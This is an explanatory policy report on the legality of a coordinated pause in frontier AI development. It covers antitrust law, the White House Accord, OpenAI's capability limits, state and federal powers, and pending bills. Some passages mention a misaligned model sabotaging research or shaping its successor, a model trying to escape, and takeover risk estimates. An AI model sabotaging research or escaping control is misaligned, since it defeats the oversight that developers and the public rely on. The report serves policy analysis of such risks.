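Felstead also points out that firm commitments, duties to notify rivals, verification and penalties would make a pause more likely to hold, but a plaintiff would use them to prove that an agreement existed. The companies could not rely on a court to punish a defector, since American courts generally refuse to enforce a promise to do what antitrust law forbids. Someone else would have to impose the fine that made pausing the better choice in the two-company example.

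European law is at least as explicit. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements that restrict competition, and its list of examples includes limits on "technical development". In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler, which avoided a fine because it had reported the cartel, not to clean diesel emissions better than the law required. A joint AI pause would also be an agreement between rivals to develop a technology more slowly than competition would make them, although that technology might endanger the public, while the carmakers' would have protected it.

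### The lawsuit over the September statements

AI companies have already been sued for allegedly agreeing to slow down. On 18 September, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company, formerly xAI) in a federal court in California. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. They claim that the companies made the agreement on 12 September, when Amodei published his essay and the leaders of the other three responded in support, and that it makes their subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

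The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down for safety on its own. They object to rivals who "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", a phrase from the complaint quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*.

The claim looks weak on the public evidence. Praising a competitor's essay doesn't commit a company to following it, and the companies did not slow down together afterwards. OpenAI's September pause followed a security incident, and Anthropic's pretraining delay came more than two months after the essay. The complaint also cites the July statement in which AI company employees asked the government to act, but American law generally protects competitors who lobby the government together. Future plaintiffs would have a much better case against a written agreement with dates and inspections.

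### How strong are the safety defences?

The Supreme Court rejected a safety defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). An association of engineers had banned its members from competing on price before a client chose one of them, arguing that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous work. The Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act", because Congress had already decided that competition is good for the public. Judges may weigh an agreement's benefits to competition, but the engineers asked them to accept that competition itself was harmful. Supporters of a coordinated pause make a very similar argument.

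Felstead allows that AI might be different, because a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who never bought anything from the companies. A court might therefore be more lenient towards a monitored pause that begins only after a failed test, but no court has decided such a case.

David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, offers a more promising defence. In remarks reported by Clubic, he argued that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and fall under the doctrine of ancillary restraints. That doctrine allows competitors to restrict themselves if the restriction is reasonably necessary to a legitimate joint project. If three companies developed a test for concealed behaviour together and agreed not to release new models until they had run it, they could defend the delay as part of the project. They would struggle to defend a one-year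 halt to all pretraining this way unless their joint work required everyone to stop.

How companies describe a pause also matters. John Bergmayer of Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, thinks the companies hurt themselves by talking about a slowdown when they could have proposed joint safety protocols and presented slower releases as a consequence. This is good legal advice, but courts look at what companies do as well as what they call it.

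The European treaty allows an exception under Article 101(3) if the companies can show that their agreement promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary and leaves substantial competition in place. The last condition would be hard to meet if every leading developer joined, but a pause would be much less useful if some stayed out. The EU's Court of Justice has sometimes accepted restrictions that serve a legitimate public aim, but in 2023 it ruled out that defence for agreements whose object is to restrict competition.

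### Lawful routes to a joint pause

Competitors can already do a good deal of safety work together. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists joint testing, information sharing and pooled resources. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce antitrust law, said that companies could normally exchange technical information about cyber threats. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* describes that statement as a useful model for sharing information about dangerous flaws in AI models. The 2014 statement gives little guidance on agreements about how fast to train models or when to release them.

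A standards body could write common safety tests, and each company could then decide for itself whether to meet them. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives some antitrust protection to standards bodies and research ventures that notify the government. Courts must judge them by the rule of reason, and a successful plaintiff recovers only its actual losses. But the protection for standards bodies does not cover the companies that take part, and the protection for research ventures generally excludes agreements that restrict members' other research, as a pause would.

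Companies can also ask for official advice. The Justice Department can issue a business review letter stating whether it intends to challenge a proposed arrangement, but the letter does not bind courts, states or private plaintiffs. *The “Safety” Cartel* (aicentral) reports that the agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, asked for comments on a replacement in early 2026 and had not issued one by the summer. One submission suggested a market share of 25 per cent as the threshold for research collaborations. If the agencies protected only collaborations below that threshold, a pact among the leading AI companies would almost certainly be too large to qualify.

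Informal government approval does not make an agreement legal. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), oil companies that had propped up petrol prices argued that officials had known of and approved the scheme. The Supreme Court replied that Congress had provided a specific way to get immunity and the companies had not used it.

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act gives rival companies a legal way to coordinate. If the president finds a threat to national defence, officials can invite companies to draw up a voluntary agreement. Companies that follow the approved terms have a defence against antitrust claims, including private ones. The attorney general must first find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would achieve the purpose, and officials must supervise the companies' meetings. An agreement expires after five years unless the government renews it. The Federal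 Emergency Management Agency used section 708 in 2020 to let medical suppliers coordinate during the Covid-19 pandemic.

Congress wrote section 708 of the Defense Production Act largely to help expand the supply of goods needed for defence, so it is unclear whether it covers an agreement to develop AI more slowly. The Act's definition of national defence includes protecting critical infrastructure, so the argument for using section 708 would be strongest if the companies paused because their models could attack power grids or hospitals. Even then, the agreement would not bind companies that refused to join, or protect the signatories from European law.

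Congress could also pass an antitrust exemption. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) presents a bill meant to stop antitrust law from deterring legitimate work on AI security. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is a precedent, since it exempted companies that exchange technical details of cyber threats. But it did not protect exchanges about "future competitive planning", and rivals cannot arrange a pause without discussing their plans. Felstead would prefer a law that orders developers to stop when a model crosses a specified threshold, but he thinks Congress is unlikely to pass one soon.

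### What officials and companies said in 2026

Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, responded on 15 September that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both regulation and an antitrust exemption. He was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. He argued that regulation can keep new competitors out and an exemption would then protect the incumbents further, according to the Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*.

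Stanley Woodward, who heads the Antitrust Division, was more welcoming. He said that any frontier lab with a concern "would get a meeting", and suggested that existing law could accommodate cooperation on safety. Jonathan Kanter, who held the job under Joe Biden, also thinks that legitimate safety work needs no exemption. The former FTC chair Lina Khan opposes special treatment for AI too, so the scepticism is bipartisan. None of these officials has publicly approved an agreement to slow development, which is much harder to defend than an exchange of safety information.

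The companies have not taken a common position. OpenAI's top lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said the company was already working with Anthropic and Google on safety and did not need a waiver to talk to them. But Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reported in October that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, a much larger request than permission to talk.

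Smaller companies have reason to worry about such an exemption. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected to rules written by "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver". David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, called the request a pretext for a cartel. According to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*, some members of Congress also feared that a waiver would strengthen the largest developers. Gomez competes with those developers, but he has a point, because companies that control the safety tests can design them to suit their own models.

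The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, surveyed antitrust experts for *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most rejected a formal antitrust exemption, but many wanted guidance from the agencies. One respondent doubted that the agencies could lawfully weigh safety benefits against harm to competition, and warned that other political goals would be considered next. Another preferred direct regulation of AI, arguing that the major developers had already shown that their incentives were not enough to protect the public.

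### Embedded evaluators

A coordinated pause also depends on someone who can check whether each company has stopped. Embedded evaluators could do this, and Anthropic and OpenAI both promised in September to give them employee-like access. In Amodei's plan, evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. Each company can admit evaluators without an agreement with its rivals, so this step carries little antitrust risk.

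The same evaluators could serve several companies in a joint pause, much like Alaga and Schuett's shared auditor. The evaluators could confirm to each company that the others had stopped, without revealing what those companies were building. They would have to be careful about what else they told each company, since courts can find an illegal agreement between rivals who coordinate through a go-between.

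Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside large banks. Both work among employees and see confidential records. But bank supervisors work for the government, the bank cannot refuse them, and their agency can order it to change its conduct. Embedded evaluators are there because the company agreed to admit them. Amodei wants governments to require other frontier companies to admit evaluators too, which would make the two roles more similar.

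Even legal powers do not guarantee that supervisors will act. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, the Federal Reserve found that its supervisors had identified problems but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough. An AI evaluator who notices that a company has broken a pause would likewise need someone to tell who has the authority to act on it.

So far, the companies do not seem to have given all the access they promised. Thezvi welcomes the evaluators' presence but writes that the commitment "has not entirely survived contact with reality". He thinks full access is expensive and annoying to provide because companies need to protect their intellectual property. He is an outside commentator, so an evaluator's own account would be better evidence. Still, METR and Redwood Research's pilot review of OpenAI supports his general point, since it left the company's fixes unverified.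 The records of chip use and training runs that would verify a pause may be easier to share than research ideas.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, subtitled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Zuckerberg, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Amodei and Musk. On a single page, they committed their companies to four layers of control:

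- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use, and that stop them from hacking other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and has problems fixed;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who makes the same assessment;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and ensures that the company acts on them.

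The signatories of the White House's four-point AI accord did not agree to pause, slow down or limit what their models can do. The accord, quoted at length in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, begins with the belief that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". Making each company responsible for its own safety is almost the opposite of a coordinated pause, in which one company's failure stops the others, and is much safer under antitrust law.

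Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the Accord is voluntary. It creates no legal duty. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the signatories did not choose a common auditor or testing method. Two companies could therefore both comply while their auditors looked for different things.

Two parts of the Accord could still help a later agreement. The companies promised to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, and they accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the Justice Department also cited the Accord's call for rigorous internal controls in a 3 December memo on how companies should use AI. A prosecutor might therefore ask a company about those controls after an incident. But the department also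 wrote that it would not be a "general regulator" of AI, so it is unlikely to police the Accord.

### OpenAI's proposed limits

On 30 November, the day Anthropic announced its pretraining delay, OpenAI went further than the Accord. *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and Brockman, proposed shared limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved. Before passing each capability threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient.

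They argued that the first threshold should depend on monitorability, meaning how well people can tell what a model is doing and why. They also wrote that OpenAI had paused in September without knowing whether other labs were following comparable standards, which put it at a real competitive disadvantage. The complaint is reasonable, because a company can't tell how much its caution achieves if it doesn't know what the others are doing. OpenAI would also benefit if its rivals had to accept the same restrictions.

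OpenAI favours perplexity as a measure of capability, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower number means better prediction. The model processes text in short pieces called tokens. If it gives the *i*-th token of a text the probability *p<sub>i</sub>*, its perplexity over *N* tokens is exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p<sub>i</sub>*). A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, as if it were guessing among ten equally likely options each time.

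The advantages of perplexity are that it takes little compute to measure, it can track progress during pretraining, and models do not reach a perfect score on it as they do on an exam. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for shared measures of progress in an essay on 22 November, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, and OpenAI has since published its own perplexity results over time.

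But two companies cannot directly compare their perplexity figures if their models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models assign the same overall probability to a passage, but one divides it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,250. If the first has a perplexity of 10, the second has a perplexity of about 6.3, although both predict the passage equally well. Measuring prediction per character removes this difference. The companies would also need to use the same text and keep it secret, because a model that saw the text in training will predict it too easily.

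A larger problem is that perplexity mostly reflects pretraining. Reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and better tools can each make a model much better at hacking or research without making it better at predicting ordinary text. If companies agreed on a perplexity limit alone, they could stop pretraining just short of it and put more effort into reinforcement learning, the focus of most of the 2026 halts. That is a good reason to insist on the other evaluations, but OpenAI has not specified how much each should count.

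Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that OpenAI's proposal does not specify the first limit, who would check compliance or the consequence for breaking the rules. In a post quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, Altman called it a "high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot. Specifying those details would also raise the legal problem again, because competitors who agree on a maximum capability for their products are limiting technical development. To adopt the limits without legal risk, the companies would probably need an exemption or a government that sets the limits itself.

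## What powers do governments have to order a pause?

A government that wanted to set such limits itself could control the release of finished models, the training of new ones, or the inputs to training, chiefly chips, electricity and data centres. Governments already have considerable power over releases and chip exports. But the United States, the European Union and Britain have no law written to stop a company from training a model in its own data centre, which most proposed pauses would require.

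### Export law and emergency powers in the United States

US officials used export law to take Claude Fable 5 offline in June 2026. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can require a company to get a licence before sending sensitive technology abroad. Its regulations also treat showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export, so an order can cover a company's own foreign employees. Commerce can act quickly, and Congress exempted its decisions under the Act from most of the usual grounds for challenging a federal agency in court. A company could still argue that an order was unconstitutional.

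Export law restricts training only indirectly. If a company kept a new model in the United States and let only citizens and permanent residents work on it, it would export nothing. Excluding its other researchers would slow the company down, perhaps badly, but it could still train the model.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president block transactions after declaring an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad. It covers property in which a foreign country or person has an interest, so it applies much more readily to a Chinese company renting American chips than to an American company using its own. The Supreme Court held in February 2026, in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, that the Act does not authorise tariffs. Judges who read the Act that narrowly are unlikely to find that it gives the president power over domestic AI research.

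The Defense Production Act also lets a president allocate scarce materials and facilities and make companies put defence orders ahead of other work. Officials could in theory fill a company's data centres with priority government work, leaving no chips for frontier training. That would stretch a law meant to increase production, and most of the Act's powers lapse unless Congress renews them. In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the Act against Anthropic for nearly the opposite purpose, to remove the company's limits on military use of Claude.

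Another part of the Act lets the government demand information from industry. President Joe Biden used it in a 2023 executive order to make companies report training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and Trump revoked the order in January 2025. With a new reporting rule, officials would know which runs were under way, but they would still need legal authority to stop one.

A president's legal authority to order a halt would be weakest if no statute supported the order. In 1952, during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that President Harry Truman could not seize steel mills to prevent a strike, because Congress had not given him that power.

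### The 2026 executive order and the state laws

Trump signed an executive order on AI in early June 2026. The order relies on voluntary checks before release, according to *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), an analysis from the think tank Institute for Security and Technology. It also rules out mandatory licensing of new models, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

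The administration has been stricter in practice than its order. Within weeks it had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and asked OpenAI to limit a third. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a Senate bill requiring a licence for each release would in effect formalise what the administration already does. Companies therefore face something close to licensing, but without a published standard, a deadline for decisions or a clear way to appeal.

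California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026 and covers developers that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The largest must follow their published safety frameworks and report serious incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law does not let any official stop a training run. But a company could break the law by ignoring a promise in its framework to pause at some capability threshold. It can avoid this by changing the framework first, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

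New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version legislators passed in 2025 would have forbidden a company to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that dropped this ban and brought the law closer to California's. Illinois passed its own law, SB 315, in 2026. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* groups the California, New York and Illinois laws as transparency legislation, and Anthropic supported all three. California came closer to regulating training in 2024 with SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. The bill would have barred developers from starting to train a model until they were able to shut it down completely.

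The Trump administration has tried to discourage state AI laws. An executive order of December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to challenge these laws in court and denied some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" ones. In February 2026 the White House told Utah's Senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a Republican's bill requiring safety plans and incident reports. The bill then died in the state Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). But only Congress or a court can override a state law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Alan Butler, who leads the Electronic Privacy Information Center, has made this argument against each of the administration's attempts.

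A company could also avoid a state's ban on frontier training by running the training in a data centre elsewhere, without moving its staff. States have more leverage over products sold to their residents. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court let California set standards for pork sold there even though nearly all the farmers affected were in other states.

### Constitutional objections to a new statute

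The US Congress would have to pass a new law to give officials reliable power to pause AI training. Its authority to regulate interstate commerce almost certainly covers companies that buy chips and sell AI services across the country. The companies' strongest objections would be to what the law restricted and how officials used it.

A company could argue that a law imposing a pause restricted speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The Supreme Court has not decided whether it also protects a model's weights. A ban on publishing a model would probably be easier to challenge than a ban on training one, since training is more like an industrial process. A national security justification would also help the government defend the law. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the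 Court upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the American market, despite the effect on users' speech.

Investors might demand compensation, because the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for property it takes. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), landowners sued over a building moratorium that had lasted 32 months. The Supreme Court ruled that a temporary ban is not automatically a taking and that judges should weigh the circumstances. Under that test, a pause would be fairly easy to defend if it let companies keep serving customers, but not if it ordered them to leave chips idle indefinitely.

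Due process requires notice and a chance to respond, although in an emergency the hearing can come afterwards. Criminal penalties need clear definitions, so that researchers know which experiments are illegal. Finally, Congress should mention training explicitly, because under *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) an agency needs clear authorisation for a decision of vast economic and political significance, and a halt to frontier AI would surely be one.

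### The European Union

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission explicit powers over general-purpose models. The main enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The developer must then assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

Article 93 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission ask a developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall its model from the European market. Under Article 101, a company that refuses can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The company can challenge the fine before the EU's Court of Justice.

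These powers mostly do not cover a model still in training. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. But a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, which may be before training ends. The Commission could then know about a training run it had no power to halt. The Act would probably not apply at all to a model that a company used only for its own AI research and never offered in Europe.

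Developers that sign the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary Code of Practice promise to continue developing a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta refused. The promise resembles Anthropic's old pledge to pause because the developer first judges the risks itself, but the European Commission can take the Code into account when it enforces the AI Act.

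### China and Britain

China requires many generative AI services to pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration before they open to the public. Its 2023 rules exclude research that a company does not offer to the public, but officials can also use licences, state finance and informal instructions. In 2025 they reportedly told large technology companies to stop buying certain Nvidia chips. China's government could probably impose a pause on its own companies faster than any democracy could.

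Britain has no licensing system for frontier models, and its AI Security Institute tests them by agreement with developers. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets ministers make regulations lasting up to 30 days when an emergency threatens serious damage to human welfare or national security. These regulations could perhaps cover a data centre in Britain during an AI incident, but most frontier training happens in other countries.

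| Jurisdiction | Power over release | Power over training | Power over inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, federal | Export orders and informal requests | No general power, though export orders can exclude foreign staff | Licences for chip exports |
| California, New York and Illinois | Disclosure rules, with no licensing | No power to order a halt | Planning and electricity rules |
| European Union | The Commission can seek restriction, withdrawal or recall, backed by fines | Almost none before a model reaches the market | Member states control planning and grid connections |
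| China | Security assessment and registration for many public services | No specific published rule, but strong informal control | Instructions on buying chips, and control of land and power |
| Britain | Testing by agreement | Short-term emergency regulations at most | Planning and grid connections |

### Halts on data centres

Officials have already halted one input to AI training by stopping data centres from being built or connected to the grid. Texas paused some of this activity in August 2026. In November, American voters passed over 40 local measures to restrict data centres, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* puts the number at about 33 out of 45. Most of these campaigns concerned electricity bills, noise and strain on local infrastructure, so the results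 are poor evidence of support for a pause on AI research. A few politicians do link the two issues, such as William Lawrence, newly elected to the House from Michigan, who campaigned against a local data centre and also called for a pause on AI development.

Construction halts are a blunt way to slow training because they don't restrict the use of existing chips. A company that uses 30 per cent of its chips for training and 70 per cent for customers could still double its training during a freeze by taking another 30 per cent from customers. It would lose revenue, but a company close to a breakthrough might accept that. The freeze would also apply equally to facilities for storing hospital records and for frontier training runs, unless officials wrote exemptions.

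Blocking data centre construction takes effect late, since a data centre that a town rejects today might not have opened for two years or more. By then the company may have built it elsewhere. Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019 and began accepting applications again in 2022, under stricter efficiency standards. Meanwhile, developers built heavily in Johor, across the Malaysian border. A national halt on construction could still limit AI progress over several years, because companies need ever more chips, but it could not stop a dangerous training run that had already begun.

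### What Amodei would put into law

Proposals for direct control of AI models became much stronger during 2026. OpenAI's June blueprint for a federal law would have required the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that tests AI models, to evaluate frontier models before release. But Khan points out that CAISI could not have blocked a model, and that the company could have released it if CAISI missed its deadline. Understaffing at CAISI would have made missed deadlines more likely.

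Eight days later, Anthropic published a stronger framework. Independent assessors would test models above a compute threshold for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block or reverse a release. Amodei compared this to aircraft certification and wanted the power limited to those four dangers, with protection against political favouritism. The Decoder reported that a system for rating and assigning evaluators would stop companies from picking the most lenient ones. Quartz (2026) reported that fines would depend on global revenue and rise with repeated violations. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* described these ideas as going far beyond anything then under serious consideration in Washington.

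Amodei's November essay extended the plan from release to development. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* summarises his five principles for legislation:

1. Companies assess the risks of an advanced model before training it or using it internally.
2. Independent testers examine models, and the government can block those it considers unsafe.
3. Outside evaluators work inside each company with access like an employee's.
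4. Companies wait, possibly for 60 to 90 days, before using a powerful new model to develop its successor.
5. Companies meet mandatory safety thresholds before they advance capabilities further.

The last principle could amount to a power to block training if a regulator decides whether a company has met the threshold, because training would stop until the regulator was satisfied. If the company decides, the rule would be little stronger than the pledge Anthropic dropped in February. Requiring a risk assessment before training is weaker still, unless someone can reject the assessment.

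The waiting period would limit recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build more capable ones. If a company finished a major new model every four months, a 75-day wait would keep its researchers on an older model for more than half the time. The wait would also slow research, including useful research, on a model the company had already paid to train. A company could try to evade the rule by dividing one large advance into several small updates, none powerful enough to trigger the wait. If the law exempted safety work, as Anthropic's own 14-day wait does, the company might also describe capability research as safety work.

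Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, thinks the proposed waits are too short and would let the industry get "dangerously close to the line" of full recursive self-improvement. Thezvi supports the risk reports and outside tests but doubts they would have much force. He can't see how to specify a report that xAI or Meta couldn't easily game, and he thinks Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could game one too. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project, object that nobody can reliably judge a model's future dangers one case at a time, so a licence might give dangerous work official approval.

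Amodei also wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, agrees with much of the essay but says that Anthropic's lobbyists have promoted only one federal bill. By his account, that bill, an industry draft from October, would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only when it posed an imminent catastrophic danger. Bullock suggests writing a strong bill based on the five principles and seeing whether Anthropic publicly supports it, which is a fair test.

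### The AI Futures Project's four options

The AI Futures Project offers four options, and the simpler ones would apply the same calculation to every frontier company. The group would start with a temporary pause, replace it with either a rule on computing power or a rule on which models researchers may use, and move to a limit on risk once good assessors exist. It calls these proposals tentative and says it worked out their details in about a week.

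The first option, giving all compute to outside customers, needs little preparation, but any chips customers did not use would have to sit idle. The group also worries that reserving a minimum share of compute for safety research would reopen the argument over what counts as safety.

The second option would give 70 per cent of compute to customers, 25 per cent to safety research and 5 per cent to capabilities work. Auditors would check that the company had published its code and results, so that they would not have to judge which experiments really concern safety. A company that used the safety compute for capability research would pay for it and share the benefit with every competitor. Some of the research would still help capabilities, and the group assumes in its model that it would help as much as another 5 per cent of compute.

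Researchers might avoid testing safety methods on a company's best models if this openness required them to publish how those models worked. The group would therefore let auditors approve some secrecy and start the safety share at about 5 per cent, raising it only if the arrangement worked. A company could cheat on the customer share by paying an outside firm to generate training data with the company's models and send it back. The rules would have to ban companies from buying such data or training on their customers' activity, and inspectors would have to check that they complied.

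The third option lets AI researchers use only models that finished training some time ago, perhaps nine months, compared with the two to three months Amodei proposed. Customers would get each new model before the company's own researchers did, which would give society time to find problems. The rule would also make it harder for a misaligned model (one with goals its developers did not intend) to sabotage research or shape its successor. It would slow progress most if AI was speeding up research rapidly and have little effect if AI tools helped only a little, so even sceptics of recursive self-improvement might accept it.

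Auditors would have to decide whether a model was helping with AI research or with ordinary software, even though much of the code is similar. Companies would have a reason to label ambiguous work as ordinary software. The group thinks auditors could learn to tell the two apart, but it would rather have no exemption for safety research than one that companies could exploit.

The fourth option limits risk rather than speed. Several outside assessors with employee-level access would estimate the risk from each company's plans over a coming period, and the government would set a maximum for the weighted average of their estimates. In the group's example, a full-speed transition from automated coding to AI that dominates top experts carries a 75 per cent risk of an irreversible AI takeover. Regulation in this example reduces the risk to around 40 per cent while keeping the United States ahead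 of China, which implies a limit of roughly 1 per cent per company per month.

That limit is very high. If three companies each ran a separate 1 per cent risk every month, the chance of at least one catastrophe within a year would be 1 − 0.99<sup>36</sup>, or about 30 per cent. By comparison, US aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. The estimates are also guesses about an event that has never happened, so assessors could differ widely and nobody could show which of them was wrong.

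Unlike the other options, a risk limit would reward safer methods. A company that caught its model trying to escape might have to withdraw it, and one with strong safeguards could move faster. But companies would press the assessors for low estimates, and officials could abuse their discretion. A rule based on a fixed share of compute would be cruder but harder for officials to apply selectively.

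### What the law must define

Any law that lets a government order a pause has to settle six matters:

- The trigger, which could be an amount of compute, a test result, an incident or an official's finding.
- The scope, meaning whether the order stops pretraining, reinforcement learning, internal use, release or all of them.
- The exemptions, especially for safety research, security repairs and small models.
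- The agency that decides, with the staff and access to do so.
- The appeal, including how quickly a court must rule and whether the pause continues in the meantime.
- The exit, either a date or a condition, and who confirms that the condition has been met.

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would permanently ban AI that surpasses people across most fields and pause advanced development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had set safety rules (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). According to The Standard, the House version covers systems trained with at least 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Companies could not train, modify or fine-tune those systems, or deploy any they had not yet released.

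The scope is clear, but without an exemption for repairs, a ban on modifying models could prevent a company from fixing a dangerous flaw in one already on sale. The pause would last until the new department was fully staffed and had issued its rules, so a president could prolong it by failing to appoint people, and Congress could prolong it by withholding money. Anyone who recklessly broke certain provisions could face up to 20 years in prison. According to The Standard's summary, the bill also restricts systems that "could help create" superintelligence, and a court might find such broad wording too vague for a criminal offence.

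Definitions can take years to write. Khan notes that Congress passed a cyber incident reporting law in 2022 and that officials still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years later. There is also no agreed way to measure recursive self-improvement or loss of control. A law could start with a crude compute threshold and let the agency replace it, but American agencies normally have to publish a proposed rule, take comments and give reasons before they change a binding requirement. This process protects companies from arbitrary decisions, but it may be too slow for a technology that changes every few months.

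### Congress and the White House in December 2026

Congress has passed no law that lets the government order a pause on AI development. Democrats won both chambers in November and will take control in January 2027. The Sanders–Casar bill is still in committee. Hashim and colleagues count three serious proposals on frontier AI besides that bill. Each of the three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

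Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act goes furthest on release, as it would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy, who had published an outline on 19 November in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). The FRONTIER Act, the least prescriptive of the three, would apply to developers that train models above 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it in July.

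Trahan has since rewritten the FRONTIER Act. The July text would have stopped states from adding their own duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, but the new version lets more protective state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). This is a large change from an earlier draft by Trahan and Obernolte, which would have overridden state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, June 2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the revision would also require disclosures and audits for recursive self-improvement. Obernolte had not endorsed the changes by the end of November.

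Restrictions on chip exports may pass sooner. Leaders of both parties in the House support adding them to the annual defence bill. One proposal, according to Lau and colleagues, would permanently bar Chinese buyers from the most advanced chips and stop them from using those chips remotely. Such a law would slow Chinese developers but would not restrict AI training in the United States.

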